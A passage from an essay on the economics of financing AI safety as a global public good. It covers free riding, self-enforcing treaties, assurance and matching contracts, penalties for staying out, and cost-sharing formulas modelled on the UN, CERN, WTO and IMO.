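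For a weakest-link good, participants gain nothing by contributing more than the least willing one. D stops at $10 million, so everyone else stops there too. They may contribute even less, because a state that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to do anything itself. Varian finds that participants will reach the highest level the least willing one will support, $10 million in the example, if they act in turn and can see what the others have done. He also finds that identical participants choose the best level without any agreement, because any participant that contributed less would reduce its own benefit. The shortfall in the example comes entirely from D caring less than the others.

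Theory therefore predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which participants chose one after another, strongly confirmed this prediction.

A new safety technique comes closest to being a best-shot good, because it only has to be discovered once. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, puts basic advances in robustness and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) in this category. It still makes sense to pay for several research teams, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. The best-shot model leaves out this uncertainty, so it treats a second team as a waste of money.

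Adoption by every frontier developer is closer to a weakest-link good. If four out of five developers stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, someone who wants that help can go to the fifth. Spending more on the most careful developer achieves little, and the least careful one may lack willingness rather than money. Blomquist and colleagues go further and call for basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever AI is developed or used.

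Adoption by developers may not require every country's cooperation. A review of Barrett's book, also called *Why Cooperate?*, points out that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. Similarly, a country without a frontier developer can't be the weak link in how such developers train their models, though it could be one in how people use them. Most real cases are also less extreme than a pure weakest-link case. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) describes intermediate "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. For example, safeguards at four developers still do some good if a fifth developer has none but its model is less capable.

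A broad research base is more like a sum, because each trained researcher, replicated experiment and shared set of tests adds to it, whoever pays. Blomquist and colleagues give common standards for assessing safety as a different example of an aggregate effort, and warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. But if developers can escape a standard by moving, its strength depends on the laxest country, which makes it look more like a weakest-link good.

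### Is AI safety a public good at all?

The argument depends on AI safety being a public good, or close to one. Blomquist and colleagues think this varies across the parts of AI safety. A world without AI catastrophes is a public good because no country can keep others from enjoying it. Compute, money and specialists are not, since a researcher working on one project isn't available for another. Safety knowledge falls in between. While its discoverer keeps it secret or patents it, it is a club good, like an academic journal that only subscribers can read.

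A country free rides when research its neighbours paid for makes it safer, even if every tool they used was private property. But private ownership weakens the case for jointly funding methods that one developer then keeps to itself.

A more serious objection is that a leading state may gain enough to pay alone. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the means and motive to provide a public good regardless of what others do. A country that is home to several frontier developers has much to lose from an AI disaster. It could set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and everyone else would benefit without a treaty or a fund. State A is in this position, so the world gets $40 million of research.

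But $40 million is still well short of $100 million. The example also leaves out rivalry. If A believes a competitor is spending on military AI or economic advantage instead of safety, it may decide it can't afford to spend even $40 million. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off putting safety first but neither dares to. They also warn that great powers acting separately could make the race worse. The privileged-group argument is therefore a good reason to expect some spending on safety, though it doesn't show that the amount will be enough.

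Some people object on moral grounds to calling AI safety a global public good. The label makes it seem natural for everyone to contribute, but unsafe AI may also be a harm that a few companies and governments impose on the rest of the world, in which case those few should pay. Blomquist and colleagues recognise the danger that the label will dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. Safety can be a shared benefit even when a few actors create the risk, so the label alone can't settle who should pay.

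Safety research also overlaps with research that makes AI more capable. For instance, better methods for seeing how a model works may help both those supervising it and those trying to make it more powerful. According to Blomquist and colleagues, monitoring tools, test protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capability research fairly cleanly, but reliability work and much alignment research cannot. A state that regards results from such overlapping research as a strategic advantage will hesitate to share them or to pay for a rival's access to them. The overlap also makes it easier to pass off ordinary product development as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

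Poorer states worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and the growth it could bring. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. The United Nations climate convention addressed this fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics reply that safe AI could enrich every economy enough to make up for the delay. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that poor countries can rely on this, because without a say in the rules they may miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

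D's v of 10 in the example may be too high. If safety work comes with rules that hold back D's economy, D's v could be negative, and D would then oppose the spending instead of just declining to pay. D's opposition matters little for published research, which can go ahead without D, but much more for safeguards that have to work wherever people use AI.

### What developers pay for anyway

Developers have their own reasons to spend money on safety, since reliable models are easier to sell than, for example, an AI agent that might delete a customer's files. Olson and Zeckhauser found that private benefits of this kind reduce the shortfall in an alliance, as they did with Portugal's army. In the example, the extra benefit of 20 × ln(g) from A's own payment raises what A pays from $40 million to $60 million, and raises the best total from $100 million to $120 million. Spending reaches half of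 the best level instead of 40%, but it is still $60 million short.

Private benefits also influence which safety work gets done. A developer has most reason to fix the faults that its customers notice. It has less reason to look for rare failures that would mostly hurt other people, particularly if the damage would far exceed what the company could pay. It may fund research on deceptive models but keep the results private, since publishing them would help its competitors just as much.

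Commercial motives still lead companies to do some safety work that customers don't see. The safeguards against biological weapons that several companies introduced in 2025 mainly protect people who will never buy their products. Fear of scandal or regulation may explain these safeguards just as well as conscience does, and either motive can weaken when competition increases.

Independent testing and verification of commitments are probably the hardest work to fund voluntarily. A developer can test its own model, but it can't provide the independence that would make outsiders believe the results. Making itself easier to inspect may earn it some trust, but also risks exposing its secrets and mistakes. Much of the benefit goes to governments, competitors and the public, and each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

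## Which agreements make states and donors more willing to pay?

Acting separately, the four states in the example spend $40 million a year on safety research, and A pays all of it. The best amount for the group would be $100 million. Suppose they agree to fund that amount, with A paying $50 million, B $26 million, C $16 million and D $8 million. All four gain from this deal, but each would gain more if the others paid and it did not.

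The table shows each state's yearly benefit minus its payment, in millions of dollars. In the last column, the state stays out and the other three spend the amount that is best for them as a group.

| State | Payment in the deal | No deal | All four join | It alone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 107.6 | 134.2 | 163.8 |
| B | 26 | 110.7 | 112.2 | 127.5 |
| C | 16 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 87.6 |
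| D | 8 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 45.0 |

D's choice depends mostly on what it expects the other three to do if it refuses. If one refusal ends the agreement, D joins, because it gets 38.1 by joining and 36.9 if the agreement ends. If the others would carry on without D and fund $90 million of research, D stays out and gets 45.0.

### Why treaties tend to be small or ask for little

A court can enforce a contract to pay between two companies, but no court can reliably enforce one against a state, and a state can also decline to sign. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that such treaties can do little to improve on what countries would achieve by acting separately when many countries share the resource.

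In the example, when D leaves, the others cut spending from $100 million to $90 million, the best level for the three of them. The cut costs D about $1.1 million, but leaving saves it $8 million. By the same reasoning, A would pay at most $20.4 million to stay, B $10.7 million, C $4.5 million and D $1.1 million. These sums total less than $37 million, so no division of the $100 million would keep all four in.

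A smaller agreement between A and B can survive. If A paid $55 million and B paid $15 million, both would do better than with no deal, and neither would want to leave. C and D would get $70 million of research for free, which is better for them than paying their shares of the full agreement.

Nordhaus (2015) calls this pattern the "small coalition paradox" in *Climate Clubs*. In his simple model of climate policy, only groups of two or three identical countries are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price (the charge for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide) would be twice what it is without an agreement but only a fifth of the best level. Each new member gives the group a reason to cut emissions further, because more countries benefit, but the extra cost makes leaving more attractive. A treaty can therefore keep many members only if it requires little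 beyond what they would do anyway. Barrett (1999) found that around 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small.

D would join if it believed that its refusal would make the others abandon the agreement. But going back to separate choices would cost A, B and C about $23 million a year between them, so D has good reason to doubt they would. Barrett's second model lets countries punish a defector over many rounds, but only if they would not prefer to call off the punishment and renegotiate. Repeated dealings can help a lot. In one numerical case in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, up to 67 countries could sustain full cooperation if they valued the future almost as much as the present.

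States usually keep the treaties they sign. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) describes their record as exemplary, and a state that breaks its word may find it harder to join later agreements. But this is weak evidence against free riding, because a state that doesn't want to pay can refuse to sign or insist on a treaty that requires nothing new. Barrett also doubts that paying reluctant countries to join changes much on its own, because someone must then make the rich members pay, as with the Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries.

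### Making payment depend on what others do

A minimum participation clause is meant to discourage states from staying out by letting a treaty take effect only once a set number have joined. If there are four possible members and all four must join, any one state's refusal stops the whole agreement, so each has a reason to sign. Some treaties also end automatically if too few members remain. The FAO chapter describes one such treaty, a plant protection agreement for South-East Asia and the Pacific signed by 22 countries.

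The clause works only if the states would accept having no agreement. After D refuses, A, B and C can write a new treaty that needs only three members, and D may refuse because it expects this. If the first treaty needs only three, each state has a reason to try to be the one left out. Requiring all four also gives a veto to any state that would rather have no agreement, for example because it thinks safety rules will slow its economy.

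Donors more often set a threshold for money. In an assurance contract, as in some crowdfunding, pledges bind only if their total reaches a target, and otherwise everyone gets a refund, so nobody risks paying into a fund that stays too small to be useful. If the target is $100 million and the other three have pledged their shares, D's $8 million determines whether the fund reaches it, so D should pledge. But if the others have pledged nothing, D's pledge makes no difference, and all four may hold back. D could also offer $3 million and wait for A to cover the remaining $5 million of D's share, because A would still gain if it paid the entire $8 million.

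The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to stop everyone from holding back, and analysed it as a game in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). If the funding target is missed, the organiser refunds everyone who pledged and pays them a bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, who are asked for $80 each. Each person does better by pledging, whatever the others do. If anyone else refuses, the target is missed and a person who pledged gets the refund and bonus. If all the others pledge, the tenth pledge secures a good worth $100 for $80.

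In the four-state example, a bonus of $1 million would be enough. D would get 38.1 instead of 36.9 if the others pledged, and 37.9 instead of 36.9 if they didn't. The organiser would risk at most $3 million, since it would owe money only if at least one state refused.

This depends on every pledge being necessary. If nine people's money were enough, the tenth could go back to free riding. The organiser must also know roughly what the good is worth to each person, because someone who doesn't want it at the asking price may still pledge, hoping that the project fails and pays a bonus. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives organisers' ignorance of these values as the main reason such contracts are unlikely to raise much money. *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) studies a version that pays compensation only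 to people who offer at least a minimum price.

According to Cato Unbound, a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that dominant assurance contracts, which pay pledgers a bonus if the project isn't funded, increase the supply of public goods. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) reports laboratory tests and a small field trial of ways to raise money from individuals. A government would find the bonus harder to justify than an individual would, because the organiser would be paying treasuries for a project that never happened.

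### Reaching a target to avoid a loss

Fear of a shared disaster might make people pay without any bonus. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six. Each person received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not given. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

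A player who gives €2 every round contributes an equal share and keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing to a group that fails keeps an average of €4 in the 90% version, €20 in the 50% version and €36 in the 10% version. Success is clearly better in the 90% version, but only about half of those groups reached the target. Players had much less reason to contribute in the other two versions, and most groups overall failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Players in those added games shared the burden unfairly.

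Milinski's players knew how much money would prevent the loss. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what groups of ten do when they are unsure of that threshold. When players knew that 150 units would be enough, most groups prevented the loss, and uncertainty about its size did little harm. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, cooperation collapsed. If the threshold is known, a player's last few units can decide whether the group avoids the loss. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, each extra unit within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so players are tempted to free ride again.

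A 2025 follow-up, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, suggests that the range may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before people cooperate. An early warning that narrowed the range did not guarantee safety either, because groups didn't pay enough to be certain of it.

This is discouraging for raising money by warning of an AI disaster, since nobody knows how much research would prevent one, or whether research alone could. Funders can more easily set a threshold for something with a known price. If a shared computing cluster costs $100 million, everyone knows that $90 million won't pay for it.

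### Matching

Matching makes research cheaper for the other payers. Suppose A keeps paying its $40 million and offers to add a dollar for every dollar B pays. With $40 million already funded, another dollar of research is worth only 75 cents to B, but B now gets two dollars of research for each dollar it spends. B therefore pays $10 million, A adds $10 million, and the total rises to $60 million. A ends up about $6 million better off than without the deal, and B about $2 million.

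To reach $100 million, the match would have to be much more generous. At that level, D values another dollar of research at only 10 cents, so others would have to add nine dollars for each dollar D gives.

Once B has paid, A would rather keep its matching money, so B needs some assurance that A will pay. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes the same problem in a model of countries cutting emissions. In that model, matching works if the promises are binding, but if countries can back out, the promises are "cheap talk" and each country does what it would have done alone.

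A also has a reason to understate what it would have paid anyway. If A could convince B that A would pay only $30 million without a match, B would pay $15 million instead of $10 million. The total would still be $60 million, but A would save $5 million.

Matching has an advantage over setting a good example because one party pays the extra money only if the other does too. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, early and unconditional cooperation by high emitters was important for sharing emission cuts efficiently, but players tended to demand more for themselves as the other side made concessions.

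### One commitment for everybody

The states could instead negotiate a single commitment that applies to all of them. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this with 500 people in Munich. The participants played in groups of four. In the main experiment, they had different amounts of money and benefited differently from a common project. They chose whether to negotiate, and those who did had three minutes to make offers before everyone decided how much to invest.

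Some groups negotiated individual pledges, as countries did for the Paris climate agreement. Others tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person, as negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol. In the remaining groups, each negotiator proposed a minimum investment for everyone, and the lowest proposal became the commitment. The table shows average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group.

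| What the group negotiated | Commitments enforced | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45 | 34 |
| A separate amount for each person | 48 | 34 |
| One minimum for everyone | 83 | 52 |

In the uniform version, the player with the lowest proposal can raise it and commit everyone else to pay more too, whereas a player who raises an individual pledge commits only themselves. Under the uniform rule, nobody can end up committed to more than they proposed. Groups that tried to set a separate amount for each person reached agreement only 43% of the time, though those that agreed committed to 87% of the best level on average. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made the players identical, investment was 57% with a uniform minimum and 58% with separate amounts. The uniform rule's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from making agreement easier among people with different interests.

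A uniform payment in dollars would not suit the four states. If each paid $25 million, D would be left with 21.1 instead of the 36.9 it gets with no deal. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a proportional rule, such as payments based on GDP, may suit some funds better. But if the states fixed their shares at 50%, 26%, 16% and 8% and negotiated only the total, A would propose $80 million and the others would propose more. Because the lowest proposal sets the total, the states would pay $80 million, twice the amount without a deal, but B would gain almost nothing. This rule also lets one very reluctant member keep the total low for everyone.

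All these laboratory results come from people playing for small sums. Schmidt and Ockenfels's participants, mostly students, earned about €20 for 90 minutes and dealt with one another anonymously through computers. The experimenters changed only the negotiating rule, which nobody can do with real treaties, so the rule very probably caused the difference in investment. But such an experiment can't show that a uniform commitment would raise government payments by a similar amount, and Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that it would work outside the laboratory.

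States may find cooperation easier than students do in some ways, because they have years to negotiate, know one another and can retaliate later. But a student can decide alone whether to keep a promise, while a government may need its parliament's approval or be replaced by one that dislikes the agreement. Schmidt and Ockenfels count *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* among several less controlled studies suggesting that reciprocal commitments help. A simulated conference is closer to diplomacy, but its delegates still aren't spending a country's money.

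### Penalties for staying out

Members can also penalize states that stay out. In the example, D gains $6.9 million by leaving the full agreement if the others carry on, so any larger penalty would keep it in. Keeping A in would take a penalty of almost $30 million.

Nordhaus proposed such a penalty for climate policy. Members of his climate club would keep their carbon prices above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. He tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

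If all the other high-income countries had joined a club with a minimum carbon price of $25 a ton and no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining than staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and earn money from its own.

In the model, no region joins the club when the tariff is zero. At a $25 carbon price, a 3% tariff is enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, the tariff has to be about 5%. At $100, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff unless it is close to 10%, the highest rate Nordhaus tested.

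The tariff is a more believable threat than abandoning the agreement, because in the model it benefits the countries that impose it. But a small club can't impose much of a penalty. Barrett (2000) likens joining a treaty backed by trade sanctions to a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do, so somebody still has to get the first members together.

Nordhaus assumes outsiders don't retaliate, which is optimistic if one of them is a large economy. He also thinks the tariffs would require changes to trade law, and that governments should not use them for every worthy cause. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

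An AI safety club might exclude outsiders from its shared compute, early test results or votes on which research to fund. Withholding safety methods would make less sense, since an outsider's unsafe model could harm members too. Excluding a country that designs most of the world's AI chips or hosts the leading developers could also hurt the members more than that country, so the club would have little power over the country it needs most.

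### When donors wait for each other

Philanthropists have one advantage over states, because courts can enforce philanthropists' contracts with each other. But they can still leave a good project unfunded if each expects another to pay.

Suppose a safety project needs $10 million, and each of two foundations considers it worth $12 million. Either could pay the whole cost and come out $2 million ahead, but it would gain the full $12 million if the other paid. They might settle into a pattern where one always pays, though each would prefer that the other did. If they decide separately and have no way of telling who should pay, the stable outcome is for each to fund the project with a probability of one in six. A foundation that doesn't pay then has a one-in-six chance of gaining $12 million, which averages $2 million, the same as it would gain by paying. Both refuse 69% of the time. With ten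 such foundations, the chance that nobody pays rises to 82%.

Letting two funders see what the other does may not help, since each can save $10 million by waiting for the other to pay. A foundation can usually keep its unspent money for next year, so it loses little by waiting. Meanwhile, the research team has to pay salaries and may lose people to other jobs.

The simplest remedy is for the foundations to agree on a split. If each pays $5 million, each comes out $7 million ahead. Foundations that often support the same work could agree on standing shares, perhaps based on their budgets, so that they don't have to bargain over every grant. But a donor that wants a smaller share has a reason to pretend to be less interested. Standing shares also work badly when donors honestly disagree about which projects are good.

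One foundation could instead offer to pay half if the other pays the rest by a certain date. The second foundation will respond only if it believes the first would otherwise let the project fail. Smaller donors may also care whether a matching offer is truly conditional, because if a foundation advertises a match with money it would have given anyway, their gifts don't bring in the extra funding they were led to expect.

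A foundation can also use a match to limit how much its money crowds out government spending. In the four-state example, an unconditional gift of $10 million made A cut its spending by the same amount. The foundation could instead offer 50 cents for every dollar A spends above $40 million. A would then raise its spending to about $53 million, the foundation would add a little under $7 million, and the total would reach $60 million. To set the threshold, the foundation has to know that A would have spent $40 million anyway. If A hears about the plan early enough, it can cut its budget first and then collect the match for restoring it.

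## How should the cost be divided?

Suppose states agree to raise $1 billion a year for AI safety research. If they split the bill the way the World Trade Organization (WTO) split its budget in 2023, the United States would pay $117 million. Under the United Nations scale it would pay $220 million, and if states paid according to the AI compute on their territory, it might pay $700 million. Such formulas can be based on what states can afford, what they gain from the work, or how much of the risk they create.

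### Formulas in use

The United Nations charges its members by ability to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. The UN starts with each country's national income, averaged over several years, and makes an allowance for debt. It then reduces the income figure for countries whose income per head is below the world average. The reduction is 80% of the percentage gap, so a country with half the average income per head has its figure cut by 40%. No member pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.

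CERN also charges by income. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* based each member's share on three years of its net national income, though CERN's council has since revised the rules. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so the cost falls mainly on large European countries. In 2026, CERN is charging Germany 20.4% and Britain 15.1% of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Members also monitor what they get back. According to CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses*, the laboratory divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and classes the country as "poorly balanced" if the result is below one.

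The WTO charges members according to the benefit they receive. Its formula takes into account each member's share of international trade, according to the WTO's annual report. The table compares the UN's current percentages with those in the WTO's *Budget, finance and administration* (2023).

| Country | UN, 2025–2027 | WTO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 11.667 |
| China | 20.004 | 10.758 |
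| Japan | 6.930 | 3.791 |
| Germany | 5.692 | 7.191 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991 | 3.721 |
| India | 1.106 | 2.341 |
| Singapore | 0.479 | 2.499 |
| Liberia | 0.001 | 0.015 |

Singapore trades a great deal for its size, so its share of the WTO's budget is about five times its share of the UN's. Japan pays little more than half as large a share at the WTO as it does at the UN.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, combines several formulas to divide its budget. Under the IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991), members split 2.94% of the budget equally and divide 12.5% of the rest using brackets from the UN scale. They divide the remainder, about 85% of the whole budget, mostly by the tonnage of the ships on each country's register.

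Liberia has one of the largest registers because shipowners from other countries use it. It paid the IMO £2.8 million for 2011, the largest single payment the agency had ever received from a member, according to YNF Publishers' *Single Largest Payment* (2011). Hemmings argues in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that basing the agency's funding and governance on tonnage hampers its response to climate change. He objects that the six largest registers have more than half of the world's tonnage but only 0.5% of its GDP. A state that pays most of the cost will expect a large say in decisions, even if most of the people affected live elsewhere. Curl suggests separating payments from votes, as CERN does by giving each member one vote whatever it pays.

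Curl likes the WTO and IMO formulas because members that gain more pay more. For joint AI research, he suggests charging each country by its number of researchers or papers. Italians make up 16.1% of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3%, so on that basis Italy would pay more than Germany. Because members might game the formula, Curl recommends capping their dues and hiring on merit. The formula has a further problem for a safety fund, which would be charging countries for each safety researcher while trying to get them to train more.

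None of these bodies charges purely by responsibility for a risk. The IMO comes closest, because a country with a large fleet depends heavily on shipping rules and also has more ships that could cause an accident. Compute is a similar measure for AI, because a country with many data centres is likely to gain a lot from AI and may also be where a dangerous system is trained. States could therefore agree to pay by compute without agreeing on whether they are paying for a benefit or a risk.

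### Why benefit shares can fail

Charging each of the four states in the earlier example in proportion to its benefit seems fair. A would pay $40 million of a $100 million programme, B $30 million, C $20 million and D $10 million. But B, C and D would be slightly worse off than they are now, when A spends $40 million and they pay nothing. The table shows each state's yearly benefit minus its payment, in millions of dollars.

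| State | No deal | Payments of 40, 30, 20 and 10 | Payments of 50, 26, 16 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 107.6 | 144.2 | 134.2 |
| B | 110.7 | 108.2 | 112.2 |
| C | 73.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| D | 36.9 | 36.1 | 38.1 |

Under benefit shares, B pays for all the research, including the part it already gets for free. But B gains only from the increase from $40 million to $100 million of research, which is worth about $27.5 million to it. C would pay up to $18.3 million for the same increase and D up to $9.2 million. These amounts total $55 million, so A has to pay at least $45 million for everyone to gain. A would still gain if it paid as much as $76 million, which leaves plenty of room for bargaining.

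Dividing the cost by ability to pay can fail for the same reason. If D is rich but cares little about the research, its share under an income-based formula could easily exceed $9.2 million, and D would do better to stay out.

Olson and Zeckhauser expected large allies' share of the costs to exceed their share of the benefits. In their 1964 figures, the United States had about 60% of the NATO countries' combined national product and paid about 71% of their defence spending. They used division in proportion to benefits only as a standard of comparison and did not recommend it. They noted that the burden would be very regressive if the largest ally had the lowest income per head. Their theory concerns countries that decide separately, but it also matters for a negotiated formula because small states compare any offer with what they already get for free.

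*International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) reports, however, that since the end of the Cold War, countries' behaviour has diverged markedly from what Olson and Zeckhauser predicted. It suggests treating defence as several different goods instead of one. That makes sense, since American forces also served purposes outside Europe, so only part of the American budget contributed to its allies' security.

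AI safety work also serves both national and shared interests. If the United States tests models for its own military, it may want the cost counted toward its share, while other states may doubt that they benefit. Negotiators therefore have to agree on which spending counts before they argue about percentages.

### The bill for a $1 billion fund

The table shows how three formulas would divide the cost of a $1 billion fund, in millions of dollars a year. Only the UN column uses published shares. The compute column assumes that the United States hosts 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and everyone else 15%. The last column assumes that developers earn $200 billion a year from AI and pay 0.5% of it, with American companies earning 80% of the total, Chinese companies 10% and others 10%.

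| Payer | UN scale | Share of AI compute | Levy on developers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States or its developers | 220 | 700 | 800 |
| China or its developers | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 580 | 150 | 100 |

The assumed shares are round numbers chosen for illustration, and each percentage point is worth $10 million. Even if the shares are inaccurate, the United States pays more when the cost is divided by compute than under the UN scale, as long as it hosts more than 22% of total compute.

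On the UN scale, Japan would owe $69 million, Germany $57 million, Britain $40 million, France $39 million and Italy $28 million. Together these five would pay more than the United States, although far more of the leading developers are American. They could reasonably object that they were paying to fix problems created by someone else's industry. China would object to paying almost as much as the United States. India would owe only $11 million and Liberia $10,000.

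The American government might refuse to take part. It is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). A fund with fewer members has to rescale everyone's share. In a scale published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), for instance, Brazil's share rises from 1.411% to 2.164%. If the United States stayed out of the AI fund and the 22% ceiling remained, China would owe $220 million instead of $200 million, and Germany would owe about $77 million instead of $57 million.

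Charging states by compute would match their contributions more closely to the risk. The United States would object to the size of its bill, and countries that host data centres for foreign companies would object to paying for those companies' models. The General Assembly also requires the UN's experts to use only "reliable, verifiable and comparable data", and states publish nothing of that quality about AI compute. Each state would have a reason to underreport, and military data centres would be especially hard to count. A compute formula would therefore need some of the verification methods that the fund is supposed to develop.

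A levy on revenue relies on figures that companies already keep, but those figures can be misleading. A company that gives its models away may earn little from a dangerous one. Another may sell AI as part of a search engine or an office package and attribute whatever share of the price suits it to AI. American developers would complain that they were paying for a fund that foreign governments control, though they could probably pass some of the cost on to customers around the world.

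States could combine formulas, as the IMO does. If half the money were divided according to the UN scale and half according to compute, the United States would pay $460 million, China $175 million and everyone else $365 million. This looks like a more promising starting point than any single formula, because every group could point to a principle it accepts. But the fund would depend heavily on the United States.

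### Dues, gifts and arrears

States can make such payments compulsory or leave them to each government. An assessed contribution is one that members owe under an agreed formula, while a donor can change or withdraw a voluntary contribution at will. Curl, who prefers dues for essential work, offers five principles for funding an AI organisation:

- Dues should match members' incentives with those of the organisation.
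- The organisation should be flexible with members that can't pay in full, but able to penalise those that don't pay.
- Its core work should survive the loss of every voluntary contribution.
- It should have formal rules for earmarked gifts, which donors restrict to a particular purpose.
- It should earn some of its own income.

Curl worries that an AI organisation will sometimes have to upset its members. Anything that seems to shift power towards the United States will annoy China, and vice versa, so neither should be able to stop the work by withdrawing a voluntary contribution. Many organisations have little protection against this. Voluntary contributions made up 95% of the International Organization for Migration's budget in 2024 and more than 75% of the World Health Organization's. According to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite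 Funding Constraints in 2025*, unrestricted contributions to the WTO's Global Trust Fund, a small programme that pays for technical assistance, stayed below 3 million Swiss francs for a second year in 2025. Funding was at its lowest level in 25 years, even though the number of donors had risen.

Dues are safer only if members pay them. By 30 September 2026, the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, of which $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and the rest for peacekeeping. By then, 141 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). In 1966, Olson and Zeckhauser complained that the nations failing to meet their UN quotas were mostly smaller ones. A formula can stop small states from free riding and still leave the organisation short of money if its largest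 member doesn't pay.

Other international bodies also face late payments from the United States. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) charges its members almost the same percentages as the UN. At the end of February 2026, the United States owed it $90 million and €58 million from 2025 and earlier, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). At the WTO, the United States was one of 29 members facing penalties for late payment in March. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (2026) reported that the organisation planned to cut spending from 204.9 million Swiss francs to 183.4 million until the money arrived.

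Some arrears come from disagreement about the formula. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of its peacekeeping costs, but Congress set a limit of 25% in 1994. Legis1 cites a Congressional Research Service report that attributes the growth of the peacekeeping debt to this gap. An AI fund could face the same problem if diplomats agreed to a share that their parliaments had not accepted.

Gifts don't necessarily make up for unpaid dues. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) describes how the UN system lost both at once, as members paid their dues late and large donors, including the United States, cut voluntary aid. Curl's third principle protects an organisation from donors who withdraw gifts, but not from a large member that stops paying its dues. To withstand that, it also needs reserves, and the UN began 2026 without any. One of the UN's rules makes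 the shortage worse by requiring it to return unspent money to its members even if it never received that money, as The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* (2026) reported.

The usual penalty for arrears is losing a vote. Venezuela lost its vote in the General Assembly after falling two years behind, when it owed $38 million. IMO members can also lose their votes, but may apply for an exemption if they give reasons and a payment schedule. Sometimes a member may have the money but be unable to transfer it. Russia's transport ministry told the IMO that sanctions had stopped it from transferring £370,000 to the agency's British bank accounts, and Lloyd's List reported that the agency did not apply its voting ban. An AI fund that includes states under sanctions would need a lawful way to receive their money.

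CERN has been more flexible with members in trouble. It suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis so that Greece could keep its own research institutes open. It also waived Ukraine's contribution for the year and asked the other members to cover it in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026). Ukraine owed only about a million francs, so this cost Germany roughly 210,000 francs. Covering a missing contribution would be far more expensive if the United States stopped paying its 22% of an AI fund, because every other member would have to pay 28% more.

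Curl suggests that an AI organisation could withhold scientific reports, model tests or compute from members that don't pay. This might persuade a country with little compute of its own to pay, but it would have less effect on the United States or China. Taking away a member's vote may also have little effect if its government has lost interest in the fund.

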